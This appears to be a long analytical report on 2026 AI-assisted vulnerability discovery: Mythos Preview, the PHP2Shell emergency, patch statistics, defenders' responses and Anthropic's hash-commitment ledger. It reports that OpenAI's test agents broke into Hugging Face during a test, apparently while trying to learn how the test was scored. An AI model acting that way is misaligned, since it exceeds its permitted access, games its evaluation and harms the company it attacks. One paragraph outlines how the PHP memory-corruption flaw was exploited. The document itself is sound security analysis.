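Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes on one Tuesday each month. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, subtitled "The AI Apocalypse is Here", Johannes Ullrich (2026) of the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center counted 622 vulnerabilities, 62 of them critical, and another 427 in Chromium, the open-source code on which Microsoft's Edge browser is built. Kovacs (2026) reported the October total in the SecurityWeek news article *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*.

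The monthly total appears to have more than doubled between July and October, but the two writers may have counted different products. If the October figure includes Chromium, the comparable July figure is 1,049 and the increase is about 35%.

Attackers were already exploiting two of the flaws Microsoft patched in July, and one of those it patched in October, before the patches came out. Known attacks therefore did not rise along with known flaws, although attackers may have exploited other flaws after studying the patches.

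Microsoft, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, had said in the spring that its monthly totals would keep growing for some time. A company that searches its own products with a better tool will publish more flaws, whether or not criminals have a similar one. The totals are good evidence that AI helps people find vulnerabilities but poor evidence of misuse, and they may even mean that Windows is becoming safer.

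They also make the extra work for a hospital look larger than it is. Ullrich pointed out that an organisation still owns the same number of Microsoft products, and installing an update takes little longer when it fixes more flaws. The serious burden falls on the people who write the patches and on anyone whose machines must be restarted more often.

### The events of "Black October"

Several security emergencies came within days of one another in October. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, wrote that practitioners had named the month "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) found the name in online forums, where one user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cybersecurity.

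The sources list different events. The table draws on Sundararajan's account, a Hindustan Times article and an Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece, *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*.

| Event | What happened | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| eMudhra certificates | Someone revealed that keys meant to be 116 digits long had three digits or fewer | The company said AI "possibly" found them |
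| PHP | Researchers found two flaws that could let attackers take over web servers | Researchers used AI to find them |
| GitLab | The company fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score | "Probably" found with AI |
| Java | Oracle fixed a flaw with a score of 9.1 out of 10 | "Probably" found with AI |
| LiteLLM | Attackers published a false update that stole passwords and keys | None reported |
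| Zeabur | An attacker read more than 3.2 million records of customers' settings | None reported |
| Danish population register | Someone took data on 8.8 million people | None reported |

The last three were successful attacks, and two of them depended on old weaknesses. Zeabur, which runs other companies' software, had left administrators' passwords in plain text. In Denmark, an anonymous hacker claimed to have logged in with a former employee's leaked password, though nobody has confirmed this. The first four events began with someone finding a flaw, and AI's part in three of them was only a guess. The name "Black October" therefore covered both discoveries that AI may have helped make and thefts that seem not to have needed AI.

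### How the PHP flaws became an emergency

PHP is a programming language that about 70% of websites use. It limits how much memory each visitor's request can use. When a request reached the limit, PHP could stop halfway through preparing its internal records, and its clean-up routine would then treat the unfinished records as valid. An attacker who made a request fail at exactly the right moment could corrupt the server's memory and run commands on it. A second flaw could let records from a failed request survive and disrupt the next one. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) warned that with one way of running PHP, the attack could begin before any of the website's own code ran.

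The PHP Group, which develops the language, had seen signs of the memory problem in 2024. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a Japanese report based on the group's account, explains that nobody knew how to exploit it at the time and the developers could not agree on a fix.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Calif had used OpenAI's models, so the two reports are not fully separate evidence of what AI can do. Google's security company Wiz reported another route on 24 August. Sundararajan writes that Wiz used in-house models.

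A person still chose where to look. Calif's researchers built on a similar bug from 2004, according to Daniel Card, a security consultant interviewed for ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Even so, three organisations using at least two different AI systems had found ways to attack PHP within two weeks, which supports Anthropic's April forecast that such abilities would soon spread. But all three were trying to protect people, and Anthropic was mainly worried about others getting the same tools.

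The PHP Group planned to publish the fix on 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online with an inflated severity score but no technical details. The group brought the release forward by a day. About half an hour after the group announced the change, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working on several targets. Copies spread after Calif deleted the original. The next morning, the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix more than six hours early, which allowed attackers to compare the old and new versions and see what had changed.

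Attackers already had tools by then. Fastly, a company that filters traffic to websites, reports in *PHP2Shell* that it saw the first tool with that name, the nickname of the two flaws, at 03:59 on 21 October, about eight hours after the video appeared. It saw the most widespread exploit kit at 05:11, also before Chainguard's release at 07:41. Somebody may have known even earlier. Amazon recorded an attempt on one of its decoy servers on 17 October but could not explain how the attacker had learned of the flaw, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026).

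OpenAI announced its part in the discovery on the day the details leaked, and Sundararajan says this spread the news far beyond security specialists. The flaws were real, even if OpenAI chose the timing for publicity.

### Millions of attempts and a handful of break-ins

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take their systems offline if they could not patch them. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so as a precaution. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that the company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions.

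Attempts are a poor measure of damage, and some of them were not attacks. Fastly collected about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and the senders labeled about a third of them as defensive checks. Fastly also tested two patterns that people were sharing as signs of the attack. In the hour it measured, 98.6% of the matches for one pattern and 99.9% for the other came from React2Shell, a campaign against a different flaw with a 2025 CVE number. A security team that relied on either pattern would have reported a wave of PHP attacks that consisted almost entirely of React2Shell traffic.

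About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Most involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose owners had left the administrators' page open to the internet. In the most serious case, described by Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker combined the PHP attack with a Linux flaw to take full control of such firewalls. Inside a network linked to the US government, the attacker decrypted a stored password, listed the user accounts and tried passwords on every one. Palo Alto's researchers attributed the activity to a Chinese-speaking attacker. Nobody ITPro quoted claimed that AI had carried out the break-ins.

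Quick patching must have prevented some attacks, but it can't fully explain why there were so few. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026), and patches for those versions were harder to get. If patches had been the main protection, attackers would probably have taken over many of the servers running them.

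A better explanation is that the attack rarely worked outside a laboratory. Most systems place programs at unpredictable addresses in memory, and an attacker who guesses the address wrongly usually crashes the program. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 told ITPro that a large share of the published exploits were "clearly AI-generated" by people who lacked the expertise to make them work. Such failures are little evidence of what skilled attackers could do with stronger models.

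The number of break-ins could still rise. One version of the attack copied passwords and other secrets from a server's memory without running any commands, so it left little evidence. Attackers may wait weeks to use those passwords, and a victim might never connect the later theft with PHP.

### Attacks in which outsiders documented AI

It is hard to tell from the damage whether an attacker used AI. An exploit written by a model can look the same as one written by a person, and the victim usually sees only the traffic that reached its machines. Fastly, which could study thousands of requests in detail, was not sure whether AI had written any of the tools it saw. If the attacker used an AI developer's service, the developer can read what the attacker asked its model to do, but the developer's own credibility is in doubt.

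The outside evidence closest to what Anthropic had warned about is still the set of cases Google described in September, in which hackers automated attacks with groups of AI agents. In May, Cimpanu summarised research by Check Point and Palo Alto Networks on an Iranian espionage group that had begun using AI coding tools to write malware faster. The group still delivered the malware through fake Zoom websites and installers, an old trick that relies on victims installing the program.

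In the best-documented case, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July with no criminal behind the attack. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all identified AI agents as the attackers. The research group METR found that hundreds of agents had taken part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

The intrusion makes it very hard to argue that AI agents can attack only artificial targets. But it happened during a developer's own test, so it is not an example of the misuse that Anthropic predicted. In April, Wendy Whitmore forecast "some sort of catastrophic attack" connected with AI agents. Her forecast is now difficult to judge because people could disagree about whether the Hugging Face intrusion was catastrophic.

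### What the totals can show

The CVE catalogue had been growing for years before Mythos Preview existed, so a record total in 2026 would not have been surprising without it. Estimating what AI added would require comparing the total with a projection of the earlier trend. The excess would still include many flaws that defenders had found in their own software. As The Daily Dot observes, a rise in CVEs does not mean that successful attacks have risen at the same rate.

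Defenders' searches account for much of the increase. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered 400 of them serious. Anthropic relayed these figures from the two companies, which are its partners. Neither company found the flaws as a result of being attacked.

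The number of vulnerabilities recorded in PHP itself grew in the same way. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes an organised search for flaws in PHP software that began before the October emergency. The engineer running it generated demonstrations of suspected flaws, and the maintainers decided whether each was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a false alarm. Less than a month after the emergency, a new version of PHP fixed 18 more vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. The PHP team considered some of them as dangerous as the October pair.

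More searching for vulnerabilities also produces more bad reports. Between July and late October, the PHP Group published 15 CVEs and had to deal with over 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

The totals are weak evidence about criminals. Suppose, to use invented figures, that heavy searching by defenders gives Microsoft a 90% chance of a record month if criminals have tools as good as Mythos Preview, and an 85% chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.06, so a record month should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger from criminals. A sharp rise in attacks that began before a patch existed, or in break-ins at organisations that had patched promptly, would be much better evidence. So would a seized computer that showed how a criminal had used a model.

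The same difficulty affects evidence against the warning. If most AI-assisted attacks look ordinary to their victims, a low number of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### May's judgement and the autumn's evidence

By May, there was little public evidence of damage, and some commentators had judged the fears about Mythos Preview overstated. But six weeks was a short time to test a warning about what would happen as the ability spread, and most of the flaws were still secret.

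The autumn's evidence strengthened Anthropic's warnings about capability much more than its warnings about misuse. On capability, reviewers had confirmed about 6,000 flaws by November, other companies' models had helped find serious ones, and AI agents had broken into a real company. On misuse, the October emergency began when details of the defenders' own discovery leaked, and few confirmed break-ins followed. Critics can fairly say that searching for flaws, which Anthropic had recommended, created the opening for attackers. But PHP's developers had failed to fix the memory problem for two years, and if nobody had searched, a criminal might have found the attack first and kept it secret.

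Anthropic asked people to prepare for the misuse it predicted but gave no date, so under the two-year rule its prediction has until April 2028 to come true. The hospital's head of security cannot wait that long to decide how quickly her team should install updates. On 20 October, the PHP Group gave website owners about 18 hours' notice of the patch, and attackers started scanning before the patch was released. She would have needed to act just as fast even if no criminal had used AI.

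## What defenders said and did after the warnings

By the PHP emergency in October, defenders had had six months since Anthropic's warning to speed up their patching, but they had disagreed from the start about whether they needed to. On 20 May, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) described a split between policymakers, who had moved quickly, and people who work in security, some of whom thought the response overblown. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, spoke of "a really big communication gap" between the two groups. He called Mythos Preview a real technical advance, but thought the reaction went well beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would translate to real attacks.

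### Officials and large banks

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met privately with the heads of some of the largest US banks about cybersecurity risks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported. Three days after the meeting, the Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders on the same subject, and the Bank of England was planning a similar discussion, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

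The American officials had no obvious wish to flatter Anthropic, since their administration was fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But a meeting is a precaution that takes little effort, and many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. An official who gave the warning a one-in-twenty chance of being right could sensibly have called the meeting, so the speed of the response doesn't show how firmly anyone believed Anthropic.

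Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". If so, the decision partly reflected the government's judgement and is less direct evidence of what the company believed.

Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), published on 12 May and based largely on unnamed sources, reported that banks were patching in days some flaws that might previously have waited weeks. According to Reuters, the model was finding hundreds to thousands of flaws of low or moderate severity. It was also good at combining minor flaws into a serious one, so banks could no longer leave the minor ones for later. The extra patching could mean taking systems offline more often. The World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026) described similar work in the EU and Japan.

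This is the best evidence that anyone changed costly habits in the spring. But the largest banks were responding more to a list of flaws in their own systems than to a warning about what criminals might do. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and others had access to the model and could see what it found. A senior bank regulator told Reuters that the model was as powerful as expected.

Smaller banks mostly had to rely on what the large ones told them. They could not easily afford the model, which cost five times as much as Anthropic's best generally available one, and they lacked the computing power to run it on their systems. The regional hospital group is in much the same position, except that there may be no larger organisation willing to share findings with it.

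On 5 May, Anthropic's Amodei said that financial companies and other organisations had six to twelve months to fix the flaws in their software, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps*. Banks can budget around this rough timeline, which they could not do with April's "it will not be long".

### Why many practitioners were calmer

The practitioners mainly argued that defenders already knew about more flaws than they could fix. A researcher with early access to Mythos Preview told Reuters that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years. The hard part was confirming the flaws, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Anthropic agreed, writing in its May update on Project Glasswing that progress had been limited by how quickly flaws could be found, but was now limited by how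 quickly they could be verified, disclosed and patched.

Although this argument is a good reason not to celebrate the number of flaws found, it is a weak reason to stay calm, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. A tool that finds flaws faster helps attackers more when defenders are already behind on fixing them.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the security firm Halcyon, gave a different reason. She said that criminals were already very good without AI and that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour. This matters for the misuse claim because a gang that can already break in with a stolen password gains little from a sophisticated exploit. It also gives the hospital's head of security a reason to spend first on access controls and backups, which would help against either kind of attack.

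Practitioners also found the model hard to use well. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team spent a whole weekend working out how to use it before they looked for bugs. Anthony Grieco of Cisco compared a new user to a cyclist in a Formula One car. Small criminal groups would presumably struggle too, but Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected people to solve the problem "pretty quickly". The researcher with early access said that Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than older models, so at least one obstacle had already become smaller.

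Most of these people accepted the capability claim but questioned how soon it would matter. Bruce Schneier (2026) disputed the claim itself in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities better than other models. His denial is firmer than the evidence allows, since Epoch AI judged the question unclear in a review that month and found a large advance in writing exploits.

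The sceptics have their own interests. Semgrep sells tools that look for flaws in code, so a model that does the same job could become a rival. Practitioners also did not all take one side. According to a blog post by the software company AFFiNE, contributors to the emergency briefing that circulated in April included Heather Adkins, Google's head of security, and Phil Venables, who once held a similar post at Google Cloud. The contributors advised security chiefs to build "deception capabilities", meaning decoys that lure and expose attackers, within 90 days. It would be useful to know how many of the 250 or so reviewers had working decoys by mid-July.

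### What surveys of security leaders show

No sound survey has measured how much defenders believed Anthropic, or what they did as a result. Several surveys from 2026 covered related topics, but most of their sponsors sell security products or services.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CybaVerse | Security services | 141 security professionals at a London trade show, June | 87% thought advanced AI could increase their organisation's exposure to cyber risk |
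| Backslash | Security software | Security leaders and their teams | 95% believed attackers were using AI |
| Halcyon | Protection against ransomware | 100 security chiefs and senior executives | 78% said AI had made ransomware attacks more effective |
| CSC | Domain-name security | Security chiefs | 73% saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for cybersecurity |
| Cisco | Network and security products | 650 security chiefs, before the April warning | Attackers' growing sophistication was their greatest risk |
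| BCG and GLG | Consulting and access to experts | 302 security chiefs, March | They expected AI to keep raising security spending for one or two more years |

Only CybaVerse asked about Mythos by name. *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* (Greenberg, 2026) reports the results, but its headline is stronger than the survey question. CybaVerse asked whether advanced AI *could* increase exposure, which a security professional would be very unlikely to deny. The respondents were 141 visitors to a trade show, not a random sample. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be roughly six to eight percentage points, depending on the result.

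In the survey, 86% of respondents believed that models such as Mythos would significantly reduce the time attackers need, and so force organisations to patch faster, but 68% were not confident that their organisation had the resources to do so. If both figures cover everyone who answered, at least 54% held both views, meaning that they accepted much of the warning but were not confident they could act on it.

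60% also agreed that "hype" around Mythos was making organisations focus on the number of vulnerabilities rather than which ones mattered. The wording encourages agreement by assuming the hype exists, and CybaVerse's chief executive recommends better prioritising in the same article. Still, at least 47% must have thought both that advanced AI could increase their risk and that hype was distorting the response. Counting everyone who complains about hype would therefore greatly overstate how many people dismiss the danger.

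The other surveys are less relevant. The SANS survey for Backslash found that 78% of organisations had seen confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks, but victims can rarely tell whether an attack used AI. Halcyon's *The Ransomware Gap in the AI Era* reports opinions about whether AI has helped criminals, while Kaiser, who works for Halcyon, told Reuters that most threats still don't rely on AI. Both can be true, but someone who read only the survey would be more frightened. An Aikido Security survey, which ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects over safety and security* reported alongside CybaVerse's, found that 76% of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects, but this concerns the risks of using AI rather than of being attacked with it.

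CSC's result, reported in *How AI is Affecting Enterprise Security Leaders*, looks more positive than CybaVerse's, but the two are compatible. A security chief can expect AI to do more good than harm overall and still think it exposes her own organisation to new attacks.

The two surveys from before the warning provide a baseline. *Only 6% of CISOs Have Deployed Agentic AI in Security Operations* (Turner, 2026) reports Cisco's finding that security chiefs already worried most about more capable attackers. BCG (2026) found in March that they already expected AI to increase their spending. If a hospital's security budget rose in the summer of 2026, it might have risen without Anthropic's warning.

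### New deadlines and a call to act

In June, governments began to turn their concern into rules. On 10 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* explains that agencies must consider whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. A CISA official said the change was particularly important because AI was helping attackers find and exploit flaws.

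The order also lets agencies postpone many patches. When CISA studied one agency, only 1% of its vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. That makes faster patching much more practical for a small team, although the team still has to identify the urgent flaws. The Record doubted whether understaffed agencies could do this in time.

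Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December, to comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. The order does not bind hospitals, though CISA strongly urged operators of critical infrastructure to adopt something similar.

On 22 June the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly called for action. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They told business leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in and rehearse for a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

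The statement names no company or model and gives no test result. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, did connect the statement with the ability of the most advanced models to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale". The agencies sell nothing and have secret intelligence about attackers, so their agreement should add some support to the developers' warnings. How much it adds depends on whether they had their own evidence or relied on what developers had told them, and the public cannot tell. If they relied on the developers, the hospital's head of security would be counting the same evidence twice.

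### What the dates can settle

Defenders might have acted because a developer warned them, because someone independent confirmed the warning, or because an attack happened. The order of events only partly shows which of these led them to act.

| Action | Date in 2026 | What was public by then |
|---|---|---|
| US officials brief bank chiefs | 7 April | Anthropic's announcement, the same day |
| Bank of Canada meets lenders | 10 April | The announcement |
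| Large banks patch some flaws in days | By 12 May | UK AISI's first test as well |
| CISA sets its three-day deadline | 10 June | Google's report of criminal use as well |
| Five Eyes agencies call for action | 22 June | The same |

The first two meetings came before UK AISI published its test in mid-April, so officials did not wait for public corroboration. They may have had private corroboration, since government organisations had helped test the model before its launch. The large banks had the results of their own scans, which were better evidence for them than any agency's report.

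By June, defenders' actions had too many possible causes to separate. On 11 May, Google said it had caught a major criminal group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale. Reuters described this as the first known case of its kind. CISA's order came a month later and could have been a response to Google's report, to Anthropic's warning or to neither. CISA (2026) said the order was meant to harmonise and improve two earlier directives, and that work may well have begun before April.

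The clearest change of mood among practitioners came after the PHP emergency and the other events of October. The newsletter Big Technology then described security professionals as tired and discouraged, and wrote that many now thought a major AI-driven catastrophe was a matter of "when, not if". This is one journalist's impression, and he may not have spoken to the people Reuters interviewed in May.

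Patching times would be better evidence than defenders' moods. CybaVerse's chief executive cited a report by the telecoms company Verizon that put the median time to fix a vulnerability at 43 days, longer than before. If that figure falls sharply over the next year or two, ordinary organisations will have changed their behaviour, although the fall alone won't show whose warning persuaded them.

### Disbelief and lack of capacity

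Defenders who do nothing may not believe the warning, or may believe it but be unable to act. In June, Schneier found it "weird" that software makers had patched almost none of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and he suspected something "fishy" in the data. But many maintainers were overloaded, and Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in* concluded from the same slow patching that they lacked people to act on the findings.

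Maintainers were short of time before the warning. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that popular projects used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some were now getting hundreds at once. Each report could take a maintainer two to eight hours, so 100 would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty weeks of full-time work, often by a volunteer. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) added in April that serious flaws were arriving mixed with trivial ones, so maintainers could not safely skip any.

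Lack of capacity can also stop a rational defender from acting, because it raises the price of a precaution. In the hospital example, a 25% chance of danger justified spending $1.5 million on faster updates to avoid losing $10 million. If the hospital's own staff have no spare hours and contractors charge three times as much, the updates cost $4.5 million and are worth buying only when the chance of danger is above 45%. The head of security should then not buy them, even though she believes the warning as much as before.

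A defender's opinion of a warning can be a poor guide to what he does. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, called the April announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). Two weeks later, in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he reminded readers that curl still had security problems, whatever Mythos Preview had missed.

His team then stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July to recover from the workload. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained from the break. In the autumn the team brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix a serious flaw, only the third it had rated "high" since 2021. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would fix 22 vulnerabilities in all.

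By then Stenberg no longer complained that AI reports were nonsense. He wrote that the false ones had almost disappeared since the spring and that the new problem was "high volume, high quality". From 26 October the team required people to report minor flaws in public so that more volunteers could help. Stenberg admitted that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, but the maintainers were close to the limit of what they could handle.

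Around the same time, curl signed up for a free scanning service run by Anthropic, the company whose marketing Stenberg had mocked. On 5 November the service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five to be real vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong and would have introduced the weakness it described. Stenberg thought the service labelled far too many findings as vulnerabilities, and considered leaving it if the findings stayed so trivial. But the maintainers did not simply dismiss the reports. They accepted 41 of the 45 as real problems, and eleven were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

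## Ways to make a warning checkable before the harm

The curl maintainers could judge Anthropic's 45 findings because they had the code. A defender who hears that a withheld model is dangerous usually has nothing comparable to examine. Six measures could give her some evidence: reproducible findings, hash commitments, tests by government institutes, audits, dated forecasts and legal penalties for false statements.

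*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was an early call for AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out false and that other people can test against evidence. The paper argued that passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technology and institutions behind airline safety, not because of its publicity. It conceded that some important claims cannot be verified. The proposal came out of a workshop in April 2019, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and the lead author worked at OpenAI. The other authors include Logan Graham, who is also named on Anthropic's technical post about Mythos Preview, and Heidy Khlaaf, who publicly doubted that post.

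### Findings that the software's makers can reproduce

A reproducible finding comes with the steps that make the fault appear, so the software's maintainer can check it without trusting the developer.

AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw in Firecracker, its software for running many separate virtual computers on one machine. AWS fixed the flaw in two new versions. It also told users that the flaw was in a feature that is off by default and that it affected no AWS service. The notice confirms that the flaw was real, but also shows that it was less alarming than it might sound. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, but it would gain little by inventing a flaw in its own product.

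Outsiders can check some mathematical findings just as directly. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic estimated that recovering a secret key from the smallest version, HAWK-256, would take about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times fewer. A sceptic can generate a new HAWK-256 key and see whether the attack recovers it. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far beyond any computer, so experts have to check the reasoning instead.

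In June, Ottenheimer (2026) criticised Anthropic for publishing no reproduction steps in *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, a sceptical briefing for company boards. He advised companies not to pay extra for the model until Anthropic published them. The complaint is fair for the flaws that were still secret, including the browser attack that escaped the sandbox, but too broad for the patched ones, since his own briefing describes outsiders who reproduced them. One of these outsiders, Niels Provos, wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998 and found the flaw again with cheap, publicly available models.

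Confirming that a flaw is real does not show how the model found it. Carlini and colleagues had argued that a zero-day must be a discovery, because the answer could not have been in the model's training data. Ottenheimer objected that MIT had fixed the code behind the FreeBSD flaw in 2007, and that FreeBSD copied the unfixed version a year later. The model might have recognised that an old fix was missing. An attacker could use the flaw either way, so this possibility hardly matters to someone running FreeBSD, but it is a reason for caution about how well the model would do on new code.

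Someone else may also have found the flaw already. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Reproducing these flaws shows that they existed, but not that anyone needed Anthropic's model to find them.

### Sealing a finding with a hash

A developer cannot publish reproduction steps for a flaw that nobody has fixed, but a hash commitment lets it prove later that it already had the document containing them. A *hash function* turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and the same document always gives the same string.

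Suppose a developer discovers that a building's weak point is its DOOR but cannot say so until the owner fits a new lock. The developer replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet, multiplies that by the letter's position in the word, adds up the results and keeps the last two digits. DOOR gives 4×1 + 15×2 + 15×3 + 18×4 = 151, so the developer publishes "51". Once the lock is in place, the developer reveals the word, and anyone can repeat the sum. If the developer claimed to have meant WINDOW, the switch would be obvious because that word gives 312, which ends in 12.

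This toy function is easy to cheat, because JAM also gives 51. Anthropic's ledger uses a standard function called SHA-3-512, which has so many possible results that nobody knows how to find two documents with the same one. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the hash to the document either.

In April, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of unpublished documents on subjects such as a way past a phone's lock screen. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw it describes. They admitted in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which "could be empty".

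Anthropic has kept a much longer public ledger since May. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format, with the software's name, the flaw's location, the severity ratings so far and the steps to reproduce it.
2. It calculates the hash and lists it with a date.
3. After reporting the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the status and the severity ratings.
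4. When the period of secrecy ends, it publishes the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare.

Because the document is sealed, readers need not suspect that the developer rewrote its claim after learning how things turned out. The document includes the severity rating, so Anthropic cannot quietly change "critical" to "medium" later.

Claude's severity rating may still be wrong. By November, outside firms had also rated 1,868 of the findings on the ledger, and Anthropic reported that they agreed exactly with Claude in 88% of cases. But they agreed on only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude had called critical, or 56%. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by late summer, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. A head of security deciding whether to restart machines tonight should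 therefore wait for the maintainer's rating if she can.

### Dates and withdrawn entries

A hash is evidence only from the moment outsiders could see it. Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* once described each hash as published immediately after an outside firm validated the finding. In May, Anthropic wrote that the ledger allowed a finding's commitment date to "be proved". By November, it had weakened the wording, explaining that the dates came from its own records and could be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash.

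Garrity noted that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional large batches. If an entry dated 10 June first appeared in late August, outsiders can be sure only that the document existed in late August. A dishonest company could take a flaw that someone else had published in July and date its own report of it June. Nobody has accused Anthropic of this, and the company could easily remove the doubt by sending each day's hashes to an outside archive.

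A developer could also use withdrawals to hide wrong guesses. It could seal 100 guesses, open the 60 that proved correct and withdraw the other 40. Anthropic never deletes a hash, so readers would see that 40 entries had been withdrawn. But when it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash and the date. Anthropic says it may withdraw an entry because it retracted the finding, learned that the flaw was already known, or merely edited the document, which produces a new hash and a new entry. Readers cannot tell whether a withdrawn finding was wrong or its document just had a typing error.

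Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones out of 2,736, and he used these counts to question Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings its firms reviewed were real. The counts are weak evidence against that claim, because the number of fixes depends mainly on how much time maintainers have, and 91% of the entries would remain even if every withdrawal were a false alarm. His comparison of Anthropic's own figures is stronger, since the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger listed 202.

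Garrity's earlier article, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), noted in June that ten findings were past the 90-day deadline and still secret. The FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement was also missing from the ledger, though Anthropic had added it by November. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and so competes for the same readers, but anyone with a saved copy of the ledger can repeat his counts. In November, Anthropic reduced three of its totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

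The ledger is also incomplete. In November it had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had found. It contains no hashes for tests that Mythos Preview failed, so readers cannot use it to check whether the company chose its best results for the announcement.

### Tests by government institutes

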